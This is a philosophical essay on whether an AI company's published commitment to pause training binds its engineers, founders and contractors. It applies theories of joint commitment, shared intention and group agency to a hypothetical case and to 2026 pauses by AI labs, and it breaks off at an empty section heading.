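# Whether a company's commitment to pause AI development binds its members

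## What a pause commitment is, and what it could mean for it to bind

A pause commitment is a company's statement that it will stop or delay training or releasing artificial intelligence (AI) models if stated conditions hold. AI companies began publishing such commitments in 2023, out of concern that a future model could help people build weapons, attack computer systems or escape human control. A company acts only through its people, most of whom had no part in making the commitment, and whether it binds them is a separate question from whether it binds the company.

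Suppose a company has published a policy that it will stop training a model if the model becomes able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the company cannot yet protect the model from theft. Tests show that a model in training has this ability, and the protection is not ready. The chief executive orders the training to continue. An engineer keeps it running by restarting machines when they fail. She joined the company after it published the policy, and nobody asked her to agree to it. Does she have a duty to stop, or does only the company have one?

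### What there is to stop

The AI models at issue are large networks of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called "weights". Training means adjusting those weights until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Deployment puts the finished system to use, either inside the company or among customers. Release gives other people access to the model, either by letting them download the weights or only through the company's servers.

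A pause can therefore cover several activities. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause developing that model and similar ones, deploying them, giving outsiders access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. They pointed out that a developer cannot withdraw access to a model whose weights people have already downloaded. If the company had promised only to hold back release, the engineer's work on the training run would not break that promise.

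Most pause commitments are part of a safety framework, a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The eight vary a good deal in firmness. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and Google DeepMind gave examples of when the risk of continuing would be acceptable but did not plainly commit to stopping when it is not. It therefore makes sense to check that a company committed itself to something before asking whom the commitment binds.

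### How an if-then commitment works

A pause commitment is usually conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or deployment as needed to get them there in time. Its main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Until the developer can meet those conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

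Pausing is thus the fallback, and a company that builds its safeguards early enough never has to do it. This is much of the rule's appeal. Someone who expects dangerous models soon and someone who doubts they will ever arrive can both accept it, since it places little burden on the company until the capability appears.

Somebody has to decide whether the condition holds, and this is difficult. The ideal test of the weapons threshold would be to let novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can do that, so developers rely on easier substitutes. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high. OpenAI had the same problem in August 2026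 with an unreleased model called Astra. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its highest threshold for hacking ability, and it treated that possibility as enough reason to act.

Companies differ in who settles such a doubt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A real engineer would seldom see her employer openly break its commitment. More often she would hear that leadership had looked at the evidence and found the safeguards good enough. Some commitments also contain an escape clause, a term that lets the company set the commitment aside, usually if competitors do not match it. In the engineer's case, there is no such clause and everyone agrees that the threshold has been crossed. These assumptions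 make the case simpler than a real one, but they isolate the question of who has to stop.

### The people a company acts through

Here, "member" covers a company's shareholders, directors, executives and employees. Shareholders own the company and elect its directors. Directors appoint the chief executive and can adopt or repeal a policy. Executives run the business and instruct employees, who carry out the instructions. Some AI companies have changed this structure, for instance by giving a trust a say in choosing directors, but orders still pass down in much the same way.

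Members of a company differ widely in how they are connected to its pause commitment. The executive who drafted it and a director who voted for it both took part in making it. An engineer may have joined after the company adopted it, and a shareholder may have bought stock through a pension fund without knowing that the policy existed. Members also differ in their powers. Shareholders can replace the board but cannot halt a training run at short notice. The engineer might be able to halt one for an hour or two, but she has no authority to decide that the company will stop.

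### Four senses of "binding"

People who argue over whether a pause commitment was ever binding may be using the word in different senses, of which four matter here.

A commitment is *morally* binding on someone who wrongs another person by not complying. For example, a man who promises a friend a lift to the airport and stays in bed wrongs the friend, who can fairly complain. The engineer promised nothing, so if the commitment gives her a moral duty to stop, that duty must somehow come from the company's promise, perhaps because the company can break its promise only with the help of people like her. She may also have a duty to stop that doesn't depend on any promise, since helping to build something that could kill a great many people may be wrong in itself. One way to separate the two duties is to ask whether she ought to stop if she were doing the same work at a company that had never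 published a policy. If so, the danger explains her duty, and the commitment adds at most a second reason to stop.

A commitment binds someone *rationally* if it would be inconsistent for them to keep the intention and act against it. A chief executive who still intends the company to stop at the threshold but orders the run to continue has plans that cannot both succeed. He can remove the inconsistency either by calling off the run or by giving up the intention. This makes rational binding much weaker than moral binding, because a change of mind does not cancel a promise; normally only the person who received the promise can do that. The engineer never formed an intention about thresholds, so she can carry on without inconsistency. Whether the company itself is inconsistent depends on whether companies can have intentions, which philosophers dispute.

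The *legal* sense is narrower: a court or regulator can compel compliance or penalise a breach. Alaga and Schuett observed that by default nobody can enforce a voluntary pause, though a contract or a statute could change this. California has since passed such a statute. Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR reproduces, says that a large AI developer shall "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. That duty falls on the developer, meaning the company. The engineer's own legal position pulls the other way, since an employee must ordinarily follow lawful instructions and risks dismissal if she refuses. (Whether an order to breach the framework would count as lawful is a fair question, and one she could hardly settle at her desk.)

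A commitment can also be binding *practically*, when breaking it is difficult or has bad consequences for whoever breaks it, whether or not anyone is obliged to keep it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argued that Anthropic's pause commitment had raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. Those consequences fall mainly on the company and its leaders, while the engineer has more to lose by refusing to continue. A company can change this by making it somebody's job to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), those teams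 are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer on one of those teams would therefore have instructions to stop, unlike the engineer in the example, who has instructions to continue.

The four senses diverge further if the board repeals the policy the night before the chief executive gives his order. He no longer intends to stop at the threshold, so he is no longer inconsistent. A legal duty to comply with the published framework would presumably now apply to the new version. Some of the reputational damage remains, depending on who notices. But anyone who had relied on the old promise has the same moral complaint as before, and possibly a stronger one.

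### Three questions about any pause commitment

Does the commitment bind the company? Does it bind each member? And to whom does anyone owe the duty?

Whether a pause commitment binds a company is a separate question from whether it binds the company's members. When a company borrows money, its receptionist does not owe the bank a share of the debt. A pause commitment might work the same way, so that a company that broke it would wrong the public, but an engineer there would still be free to do as her manager says. Members can also have a duty that the company lacks. For example, five founders might promise one another to quit if their firm ever trained a model past some danger point, but never make this company policy.

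The third question matters because a promise creates a directed obligation, meaning one owed to a particular person or group, who may demand that it be kept or may waive it. A pause commitment could be owed to at least three parties. The first is the public. Anthropic called its earlier policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards (quoted in Williams and Freund). The second is the company itself, and Anthropic hoped that its policy would act as "an internal forcing function" on its growing organisation. The third is colleagues, some of whom may have taken the job because of the promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another.

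Who can release the engineer from her duty depends on whom she owes it to. If she owes it only to the company, the company can release her, and the chief executive's order to carry on may itself do so. The duty would then lapse just when it was needed. If she owes it to her colleagues, his order is not enough, and they would have to release her. If she owes it to the public, it is hard to say who could release her.

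### Why the question arises now

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its safety framework because it had concluded that it could not meet some of the policy's more demanding requirements alone. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let the commitment appear more binding than it was. Companies still paused or delayed training later that year. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, and paused training of its most capable models again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

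A company without a pause clause delayed its training, and a clause that had stood for more than two years disappeared before it caused a stop. Neither fact shows that commitments have no effect. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required this. But a written promise is only one of many possible causes of a stop.

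Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Philosophical theories of group commitment set out when a group's duty would pass to its members, but cannot establish that a given company's staff meet those conditions. Experiments can measure whether people keep group promises and how much that depends on having made them personally, but a high rate of compliance would not prove that anyone had a duty. Corporate documents identify who has the authority to stop a training run and what those people stand to lose by using it. Statutes and contracts determine whether outsiders can compel a stop, and whom they can compel. What employees say and do, including whether they resign, is the best available sign of whether they regard the commitment as their own. The 2026 cases show pause commitments under commercial pressure, but they are few, and most of what outsiders know about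 them comes from the companies.

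## Theories on which members bind themselves together

A company's policy might bind its members because they have bound one another. Philosophers mostly study how people do this in small cases, such as two friends taking a walk. Two of the most influential theories come from Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman. Gilbert thinks that people who act together owe each other something simply because they are acting together. Bratman thinks that their plans fit together in a particular way, and that whatever they owe each other comes from ordinary moral principles.

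The theories have different implications for different members, so it helps to add two people to the case of the company that trains past its own danger threshold. A founder helped write the pause commitment and now passes on the chief executive's order to continue training. A contractor, sent by an outside firm to replace broken machines, has never heard of the commitment. The engineer, who we will assume read the policy before she took the job, falls between them.

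### Gilbert's joint commitment

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand an explanation and tell him to get moving, but a passer-by who sees him stop does not. For Gilbert, José's obligation to Marta is the same thing as her standing to make these demands and to rebuke him if he ignores them. She has that standing even when using it would be unkind.

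Marta's standing comes from a joint commitment. People create one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed, together with the others, to some goal. These expressions must be common knowledge, which roughly means that they are out in the open and everyone can see that they are. Nobody is committed until the last person has expressed readiness, and then everyone becomes committed at once. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, gives the example of Bob, who asks Lily to dance. Her saying yes is enough to commit them both to dancing together.

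The parties are then committed to pursuing the goal "as a body". This means that together they should act much as a single person with that goal would, and each should do their best to bring this about, given what the others are doing. Gilbert explains the standing to rebuke by the fact that every party helped to make the commitment. Marta helped to settle what José ought to do, so when she rebukes him she is holding him to a decision that is partly hers.

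Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that no party can cancel a joint commitment alone. She compares a personal decision to a lock with one key, held by the person who made the decision, who can release herself by changing her mind. A joint commitment has a key for each party, and the lock opens only if they all turn their keys. Gilbert also denies that an agreement is just a pair of promises. Suppose Mike agrees to walk the dog at three and Jane agrees to feed it at five. If these were separate promises, Jane would still have to keep hers after Mike had broken his. Gilbert thinks that in an agreement the two obligations begin and end together.

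The founder's case fits this theory well. Suppose five founders met, one proposed that the company stop at the threshold, and the other four said yes. They are now jointly committed to that goal. If one of them relays the order to continue, the others can rebuke him, even if the company never published the policy.

### How someone can be bound to a goal he opposes

A joint commitment does not require anyone to want the goal. Marta might secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José might plan to complain about his knee, each hoping that the two of them will give up. According to Gilbert, they are still walking to the bank together, and each still owes it to the other to keep going. The same holds for a founder who privately thought the threshold was silly and agreed only because the policy would help with recruitment. His fellow founders still have a claim on him because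 of what he openly expressed.

The founder does not have to pretend to agree with his colleagues. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, discusses Gilbert's example of Roz, who believes that war is never justified. When Mark argues forcefully that defensive wars are justified, she says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument, and the two of them now have a joint view that she rejects. Roz may still say that she personally disagrees, but she may not contradict the joint view without a preface like that. By analogy, the founder may tell his colleagues that he finds the threshold too low and press them to raise it, but he may not act as if they had already raised it.

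Townsend doubts that what Roz and Mark share is a belief, since neither of them has asked whether it is true. He points out that a tobacco company's managers might commit themselves to the view that smoking does not cause cancer because that view is profitable. While this does not threaten the founders' commitment, which is to act, it is troubling for the judgement that triggers a pause. A leadership team could commit itself to the view that its safeguards are adequate because that view would let training continue, and each member would then owe it to the others to speak as if the safeguards were adequate.

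### Bratman's shared intention

Bratman begins with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to buy a ticket at some point, and she should not make other plans that rule out the trip. If she keeps the plan and does neither, she is irrational, though she need not have wronged anybody. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of plans like this one. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

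- each intends that they travel there together;
- each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which excludes throwing the other person into the boot of a car;
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh", and that they respond to each other along the way;
- each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does;
- all of this is more or less out in the open.

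Bratman offers these as sufficient conditions and allows that people might act together in some other way. When the conditions hold, individual rationality explains much of what Gilbert explains by obligation. For example, if one of two travellers intends that they both reach Boston and knows that the other cannot manage the luggage alone, it would be inconsistent not to help.

Bratman thinks that a participant who doesn't help his companion has not necessarily also wronged him. He imagines a string quartet of devotees of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised self-interest, who all insist that they have no obligations to one another. They could still play beautifully, each adjusting to the rest. He also questions whether people would owe anything to a companion who had forced or deceived them into taking part. In his view, people who act together often have obligations to one another, but these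 come from further moral principles, which need their own defence. One such principle is that people shouldn't let down those whom they have assured or deliberately led to rely on them.

Under Bratman's theory, the founder's intention binds him only rationally, and he can free himself by dropping it. He should not drop it on a whim, because Bratman holds that there is rational pressure against reopening a plan without new information, but new information is common in a competitive industry. Once he drops the intention, he is bound only by whatever he owes to the people he assured. For example, he may have told the other founders that they could count on him, and they may have put their savings into the company as a result.

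He might have said the same to the engineer at her interview, and she might have turned down a better-paid job because of it. Then he owes her something, even though she never committed herself to anything. Gilbert can accept this. She gives the example of someone who has regularly brought food to a homeless person who has come to depend on it, and who may now have a moral reason to continue. But she treats such duties as separate from joint commitment. So a new recruit can have a moral complaint against a founder who abandons a pause, whether or not she has any duty to stop work herself.

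### Whether taking a job expresses readiness

The engineer knew about the pause commitment, but that is not enough to make her a party to it. For Gilbert, whether she joined depends on whether she expressed readiness to join. In a review of Gilbert's 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz explains that people can express readiness by their conduct, sometimes over a long period, and need not do so deliberately. They must, however, be aware that their conduct will leave them owing something to the others.

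Members of a large group can meet this condition without knowing one another. They must share a conception of the group, such as "people who live on this island", and each must be ready to commit with everyone else under that description. They must also have expressed that readiness, and the whole group must know that they have. Gilbert regards it as an empirical question whether a given population meets these requirements.

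By accepting a job offer, the engineer openly showed that she was ready to do the work for the salary, but it is much less clear that she showed she was ready to uphold the pause. The evidence that she did would be stronger if her interviewer had asked whether she would support a halt and she had said yes, or if staff regularly spoke of "our commitment" in meetings and she joined in. Private motives matter little here, because a recruit who came for the company's responsible practices but kept that reason to herself expressed nothing to her colleagues.

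The engineer may instead have joined a commitment to accept what certain people decide. Gilbert calls such cases "non-basic". In her example, Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they will go, and he agrees. From then on Tom's choice commits them both, even if Jane has no idea what it will be. If a company's employees have committed themselves to accept its board's decisions, the board's pause policy would bind the engineer even if she never agreed to that particular policy.

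This arrangement can also undermine the pause, because she may have accepted the chief executive's decisions as well as the board's. Whose decision prevails depends on the limits of what she accepted. If staff agreed to follow the chief executive only within the board's published policies, his order exceeds those limits and the policy still binds her. If they agreed to follow any instructions they were given, she has no commitment to weigh against his order. Most people who take a job probably never settle which of these they have agreed to.

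Seumas Miller, a philosopher with a rival theory of joint action, doubts that expressing readiness could bind anyone. In *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's collected essays, he observes that a person who tells another he is ready to commit himself has so far only informed her of his state of mind. If the two then make an agreement, the agreement explains what they owe each other, and the notion of joint commitment looks superfluous. Gilbert would answer that an agreement is itself a joint commitment to a decision. The dispute matters little for the engineer, since on either view her colleagues would have to point to something she had said or done that amounted to agreeing.

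The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela distinguished acting as a private person, in the "I-mode", from acting as a member of a group for the group's reasons, in the "we-mode". Some members, whom he called operative, settle the group's aims, and the rest are supposed to go along with those aims when they act in their roles. This theory makes an engineer easier to include, because working in the we-mode would give her a reason to respect the pause even if she had done nothing in particular to join it. That reason applies only to staff who see their work in that way. The theory also does not help much when one operative member has adopted a policy and another has ordered her to ignore it.

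The contractor has no duty to stop under either Gilbert's theory or Bratman's. He had never heard of the commitment, so he could not have expressed readiness to uphold it or planned around it. Telling him about the policy would not change this, although telling him about the danger might give him a different kind of reason to stop. A company whose own staff refused to continue could therefore bring in contractors, none of whom would be breaking any commitment of their own.

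### Agreements made under pressure

The engineer might say that she agreed because she needed the job. A founder might say that his investors would have walked away if he had refused. Many philosophers hold that an agreement made under enough pressure does not bind, or is not an agreement at all. One of them, A. John Simmons, extended the argument to citizens who accept heavy duties when their only alternative is to emigrate. An employee whose only alternative was unemployment could make a similar argument.

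Gilbert rejects the argument even for outright coercion. In one of her examples, Ben agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. She argues that Ben has really agreed, because a person with a gun to his head can decide to agree rather than just pretend to. She adds that people normally know whether they have made an agreement, and that they could not always know this if they first had to make a delicate judgement about whether the pressure on them was serious enough to cancel it.

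Gilbert thinks that coerced agreements create obligations, but that people may often break them and sometimes must. If an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house, she may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room. Gilbert claims that Emily's obligation to sit still remains even when something more important overrides it, unlike the duty to help a child who has broken an arm, which disappears if the only person nearby has to attend to someone having a heart attack.

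Lefkowitz is not persuaded. He discusses Gilbert's example of Carol, who is burgling Jack's house and makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. If Jack calls them anyway, Carol can reproach him for breaking his promise, which she could not do if he had made none. Lefkowitz grants that we would understand her reproach, but he denies that Jack therefore has any reason to keep quiet. He also finds it odd to call something a real reason if morality always overrides it.

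His objection is strongest in cases like Jack's, where one party threatens the other with violence. Needing a salary is a much weaker kind of pressure, and people who make agreements for money usually consider themselves bound by them. But the engineer cannot gain much from this debate, because her agreement to uphold the pause and her agreement to follow instructions were presumably either both cancelled by economic pressure or both unaffected by it.

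### People who do not care about the goal

In *Massively Shared Agency* (2011), the philosopher of law Scott Shapiro argues that Gilbert and Bratman both demand too much commitment from the people involved. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to follow his instructions. He has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house, but if Charlie changes his mind and stays, they will have painted it together.

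Many employees of a large company are like Baker. Shapiro mentions a Microsoft programmer who draws his salary whether or not the new operating system succeeds. A company's size is also a problem for Bratman's theory, which makes each person's intention depend on the others'. Most employees have never heard of one another, so their intentions cannot depend on each other this way.

According to Shapiro, such people share a plan. Somebody designs it for the group, and most of the members accept it, meaning they intend to do their own parts and let the others do theirs. They also settle conflicts peacefully and openly, often by deferring to someone in authority. A member can accept the plan without knowing everything in it, as long as he could find out what concerns him and the people he deals with.

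This gives the engineer a modest role in a pause. Under the company's plan, she keeps the machines running until someone with the authority to stop them does so, and she must not obstruct that person. A company could therefore pause even if hardly anyone on its staff cared about the reasons, as long as somebody was assigned to stop the run and the others let it happen. Shapiro notes that people who do not care about a goal usually need detailed instructions and monitoring. OpenAI's rule for the teams that receive its security alarms is one such instruction. But indifferent staff will also continue a forbidden run if they are ordered to.

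Shapiro holds that accepting a plan does not create a moral duty to follow it. Someone who intends to follow a superior's orders and then ignores one is inconsistent, whether the group is robbing a bank or writing software. People who never accepted the plan may lack even consistency as a reason to obey, although the others treat them as subject to it.

Gilbert has a partial reply, because her theory does not require the parties to care about the goal either. Baker's difficulty is that he made an agreement with Abel but not with Charlie, so if Charlie leaves, Abel can complain but Baker has no standing to. Employees who have each signed a contract with the company but promised nothing to one another are in much the same position. In that case, the engineer's colleagues cannot demand that she uphold the pause. Only her employer can, and that does not help when her employer is telling her to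 continue development.

### Whether the obligation is moral

Gilbert generally says that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones. People who jointly commit themselves to something wicked each have the standing to demand that the others do their parts, although nobody should make the demand or obey it. The existence of such an obligation therefore doesn't imply that fulfilling it is morally right. But the obligation can still matter morally, as other non-moral facts can. For example, if a cheese will make your guests go blind, you have a moral duty not to serve it.

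Miller objects that this leaves the nature of the obligation unclear. It seems to be more than consistency with one's own decisions, but it is not moral, legal or conventional. He also doubts that people acting together always have it. For example, two strangers are in adjacent hotel rooms and cannot communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert a key within five minutes, and both know that they both know this. They will surely insert their keys, and so act together, without owing each other anything. The survey in *Intuitions about joint commitment* likewise found no evidence that people see commitment as essential to joint action.

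The objection is weaker in the founder's case, where there plainly was an agreement. But it still shows that Gilbert, like Bratman, needs a moral principle to get from the claim that the founders are jointly committed to the claim that one of them wrongs the rest by defecting. A principle that people should keep agreements freely made for a decent purpose would be enough, and few would dispute it here, since the purpose was to avoid helping someone build a biological weapon.

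In Miller's second version of the hotel example, the machine is a bomb that the two strangers can defuse only if both insert their keys. Now each has a moral duty to act, although they have agreed to nothing, because both their lives depend on it. The engineer and even the contractor could come to have a similar duty if they knew how dangerous the model was. On Gilbert's theory, a particular group of people can also demand that a member act, even before anyone has settled how great the danger is.

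### Who can cancel the commitment

On Gilbert's theory, the founder cannot cancel the pause commitment by announcing that he has changed his mind, nor can the chief executive by ordering the run to continue. Unless the parties have some other understanding, all of them must agree to cancel it. Five founders could all agree, but if 2,000 employees had also joined the commitment, a single objector could keep it in force against everyone else's wishes, including the board's.

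People can avoid this result by agreeing beforehand on the terms of release. Gilbert describes Patty, who meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks with him on the understanding that they will continue only while it suits them both. He has no grounds for complaint when she stops. An escape clause works similarly. Founders who commit to stopping unless a competitor presses ahead have already agreed on when the commitment lapses.

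Members can also authorise a board to decide for them, as Jane authorised Tom. If all the parties accept from the start that the board may repeal its safety policies, a repeal releases them all, including a founder who votes against it. Shapiro's discussion of offices supports the same conclusion. People who have agreed to obey whoever holds an office can also agree that the holder's orders remain in force after he or she leaves. An American president's directives, for example, remain in force under the next president unless he or she repeals them. Similarly, a pause policy can remain in force after the directors who adopted it leave, and their successors can vote to repeal it.

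The board has only the authority that the members gave it. If the five founders had privately promised one another to resign if the company ever trained past the threshold, the board could repeal the company's policy, but the promise would still bind them because the board has no power to release them from it. While the policy stands, an order from the chief executive to ignore it is a breach, unless the members also authorised the chief executive to set it aside.

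Gilbert suggests that when one party breaks a joint commitment, it may cease to bind the others. This is plausible for Mike and Jane, but in a company it would mean that the chief executive could free the engineer from the commitment by violating it. An example from Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, points the other way. Four friends agree to go to a shop after a television programme, but when it ends one of them stays on the sofa and the other three go without him. He has let them down, but they are still committed to going. Heim's example seems the better guide, because a large commitment would be very fragile if any one defector could dissolve it. However, a chief executive can do more than the friend who stayed behind to prevent the others from carrying on.

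Bratman's theory makes cancellation easier because any founder can give up his own intention, and the others may soon give up theirs, which depend on his. It also makes cancellation harder because a board vote does not release the founder from what he told the engineer at her interview, unless he also told her that the board might change the policy.

Members can release one another only from what they owe each other, however, and outsiders may also have a claim. Heim gives the example of friends who order a pizza together. Each friend owes the others a fair share of the bill, and the group owes the restaurant the full amount. The waiter has no grounds to complain about how the friends split the bill, and they cannot cancel it by agreeing among themselves not to pay. If a pause commitment has the same structure, a member of the public should complain to the company, not to an individual engineer.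 The founders can unanimously release one another from the commitment, but the public still has a complaint against the company that promised it a pause, provided that a company can owe anything in its own right.

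## Theories on which the organisation itself is the agent

A company can owe the public a pause only if it can make promises, and philosophers disagree about whether companies can. Anthony Quinton, a British philosopher, thought that talk of a group's beliefs and promises was metaphorical. In an example quoted in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003), he says that to call the industrial working class determined to resist anti-union laws is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. If a company's intentions work the same way, a company cannot intend to stop at a danger threshold when most of its staff have never thought about such thresholds, whatever policy it has published.

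### French on how a company forms an intention

The philosopher Peter French argued in his 1979 article *The Corporation as a Moral Person* that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and a set of rules. The chart shows who holds which position and who answers to whom. The rules, usually part of company policy, determine what counts as a decision of the company. When people in the right positions follow the rules, their separate acts, such as writing a report, voting or signing a memo, together count as an act of the company.

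The company's reasons can differ from those of the people involved. Suppose three directors vote for a pause policy. One believes in it, another wants to please a regulator, and the third secretly owns shares in a competitor and hopes the company will fall behind. The reason recorded in the board paper is to prevent catastrophic misuse, which fits the company's stated purpose. On French's view, the company intends to prevent catastrophic misuse, even though only one director cares about that.

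French's theory has a problem if the chief executive orders the training to continue. French holds that people act for the company's reasons when their actions fit or carry out an established company policy, and this order violates one. It seems to follow that the chief executive and his engineers are training the model on their own account while the company itself is still pausing, which is absurd. A defender of French could distinguish the rules about who may direct the company's computers from the policies about how to use them. An order from the authorised person would then be the company's act even if it broke a policy, just as a person can act against her own resolution.

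A second difficulty is that organisation charts often misrepresent how companies make decisions. If the chief executive and two friends make all the decisions over dinner and the board signs the papers afterwards, it is hard to see why the intention belongs to the company rather than to the three of them.

### Why a group's judgments can differ from its members'

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, defend a similar conclusion with an argument about voting. Suppose a company's policy requires a committee of three to pause training if (P) the model crosses the threshold and (Q) the safeguards are inadequate. The members judge as follows:

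| | P: the model crosses the threshold | Q: the safeguards are inadequate | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on P and Q separately and accepts what follows from the results, the company must pause, although two of the three members think it should not. If the committee votes directly on whether to pause, training continues. Pettit's own example of this structure is a three-judge court, which must hold a defendant liable if his negligence caused an injury and he had a duty of care.

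The committee cannot simply adopt the majority view on everything. The company would then hold that the model has crossed the threshold, that the safeguards are inadequate, that it must pause if both are true, and that it need not pause. Each member's views are consistent, but the company's would not be. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. When issues are connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

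- accept any consistent set of views from each member;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each proposition only by what members think of that proposition, using the same rule for all of them;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

A group that wants to be consistent must therefore let some of its judgments differ from its members' views. With three conditions, a judgment can differ from every member's view. Suppose the policy also has an escape clause, which adds a third condition for a pause, that (R) no competitor is pressing ahead. A accepts P and R, B accepts Q and R, and C accepts P and Q. Each condition has two votes out of three, but all three members oppose a pause because each rejects one condition. Voting on the conditions would commit the company to a pause that nobody on the committee supports.

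The choice of procedure also affects how cautious the company is. When a policy requires a pause only if several conditions all hold, voting on each condition is more cautious than voting directly on whether to pause. Any majority that favours a pause must accept every condition, so voting on the conditions leads to a pause whenever a direct vote would, and sometimes when it would not. A direct vote is more cautious when the policy requires a pause if a model is dangerous in either of two ways. Suppose A thinks the model has crossed only the hacking threshold, B thinks it has crossed only the biology threshold, and C thinks it has crossed neither. Two of the three want to pause, but a majority rejects each condition, so only a direct vote leads to a pause.

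The committee could also become consistent by keeping its majority against pausing and its majority for P, and inferring that the safeguards must be adequate after all. This should worry anyone relying on a pause commitment, because the committee would have reached its official view of the safeguards by reasoning backwards from the decision to continue. Pettit accepts that a group may sometimes revise an earlier judgment to fit a later one, but he argues that nobody could take its judgments seriously if it did so every time.

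In practice, a company seldom decides all these issues in one meeting. The board might adopt the rule one year, the testing team might report in spring that a model has crossed the threshold, and the security team might report in summer that the safeguards are not ready. By autumn, the company's own judgments require a pause, whether or not most of its leaders want one. Pettit describes a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then considers in September whether to spend more on everything else. Even if each member's views are consistent, their combined votes could commit the party to a set of promises it can't keep. He thinks a group with a purpose must usually let its past judgments settle its later ones, because otherwise it will lose its members' allegiance and outsiders' respect.

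Pettit concludes that a group which disciplines itself in this way is an agent in its own right. He even calls it a person, because it can declare what it believes and intends, and others can criticise it for failing to live up to its declarations, although he says it is a person "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". He answers the objection that this counts the same people twice by saying that the group could not exist without its members but can hold views that none of them hold.

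If Pettit is right, a pause policy binds the company rationally as long as the company keeps the policy. It can also bind the company morally, since an agent that can declare an intention to other people and answer for it has most of what it needs to make a promise. But the argument applies only to companies that hold themselves to their past judgments. If a chief executive can ignore any policy without having to explain himself, the company has no settled views apart from his, and it is more natural to treat its pause commitment as his promise.

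### From the company's duty to a member's

A company with a duty to pause can do so only if particular people give orders, follow them or stop working. Pettit observes that when the committee commits the company to a pause that every committee member rejects, none of them yet intends that the company pause. They have to form that intention afterwards. He also holds that it is always up to the individual whether to act for the group or for herself. So even if the company is an agent with its own intentions, the engineer can keep working without being inconsistent.

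Rovane (2014) argues in *Group Agency and Individualism* that Pettit and List cannot hold both that group agents are real and that individual humans are persons by nature. In her view, even an individual has to work to make their thoughts and plans fit together, and a whole group can do the same. Pettit attributes to her earlier work the idea that a group and an individual have roughly equal claims on what the individual does. On that view, the company's commitment would apply more directly to the engineer, because her working hours might be part of the company's life as much as her own. It would not settle what she should do when the chief executive contradicts the company's policy.

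By contrast, Garrett (1989) attributes to French and the business ethicist Patricia Werhane the view that a company's moral responsibility sometimes cannot be passed on to the individuals involved, even in principle. Garrett explains that this view is appealing because people outraged by what a company did would have a legitimate target, and people who think its managers are innocent could also be right.

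The claim that a company can be responsible when none of its members is responsible is more plausible about blame than about duty. After a disaster, it may be true that everyone did a reasonable job and the company as a whole did not. But a company that ought to stop a training run cannot do so unless someone stops it. If no member has any duty to bring that about, it is hard to see what the company's duty requires of anyone. So some member probably has a duty to act, though it might not be the engineer.

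### Roles and promises made on joining

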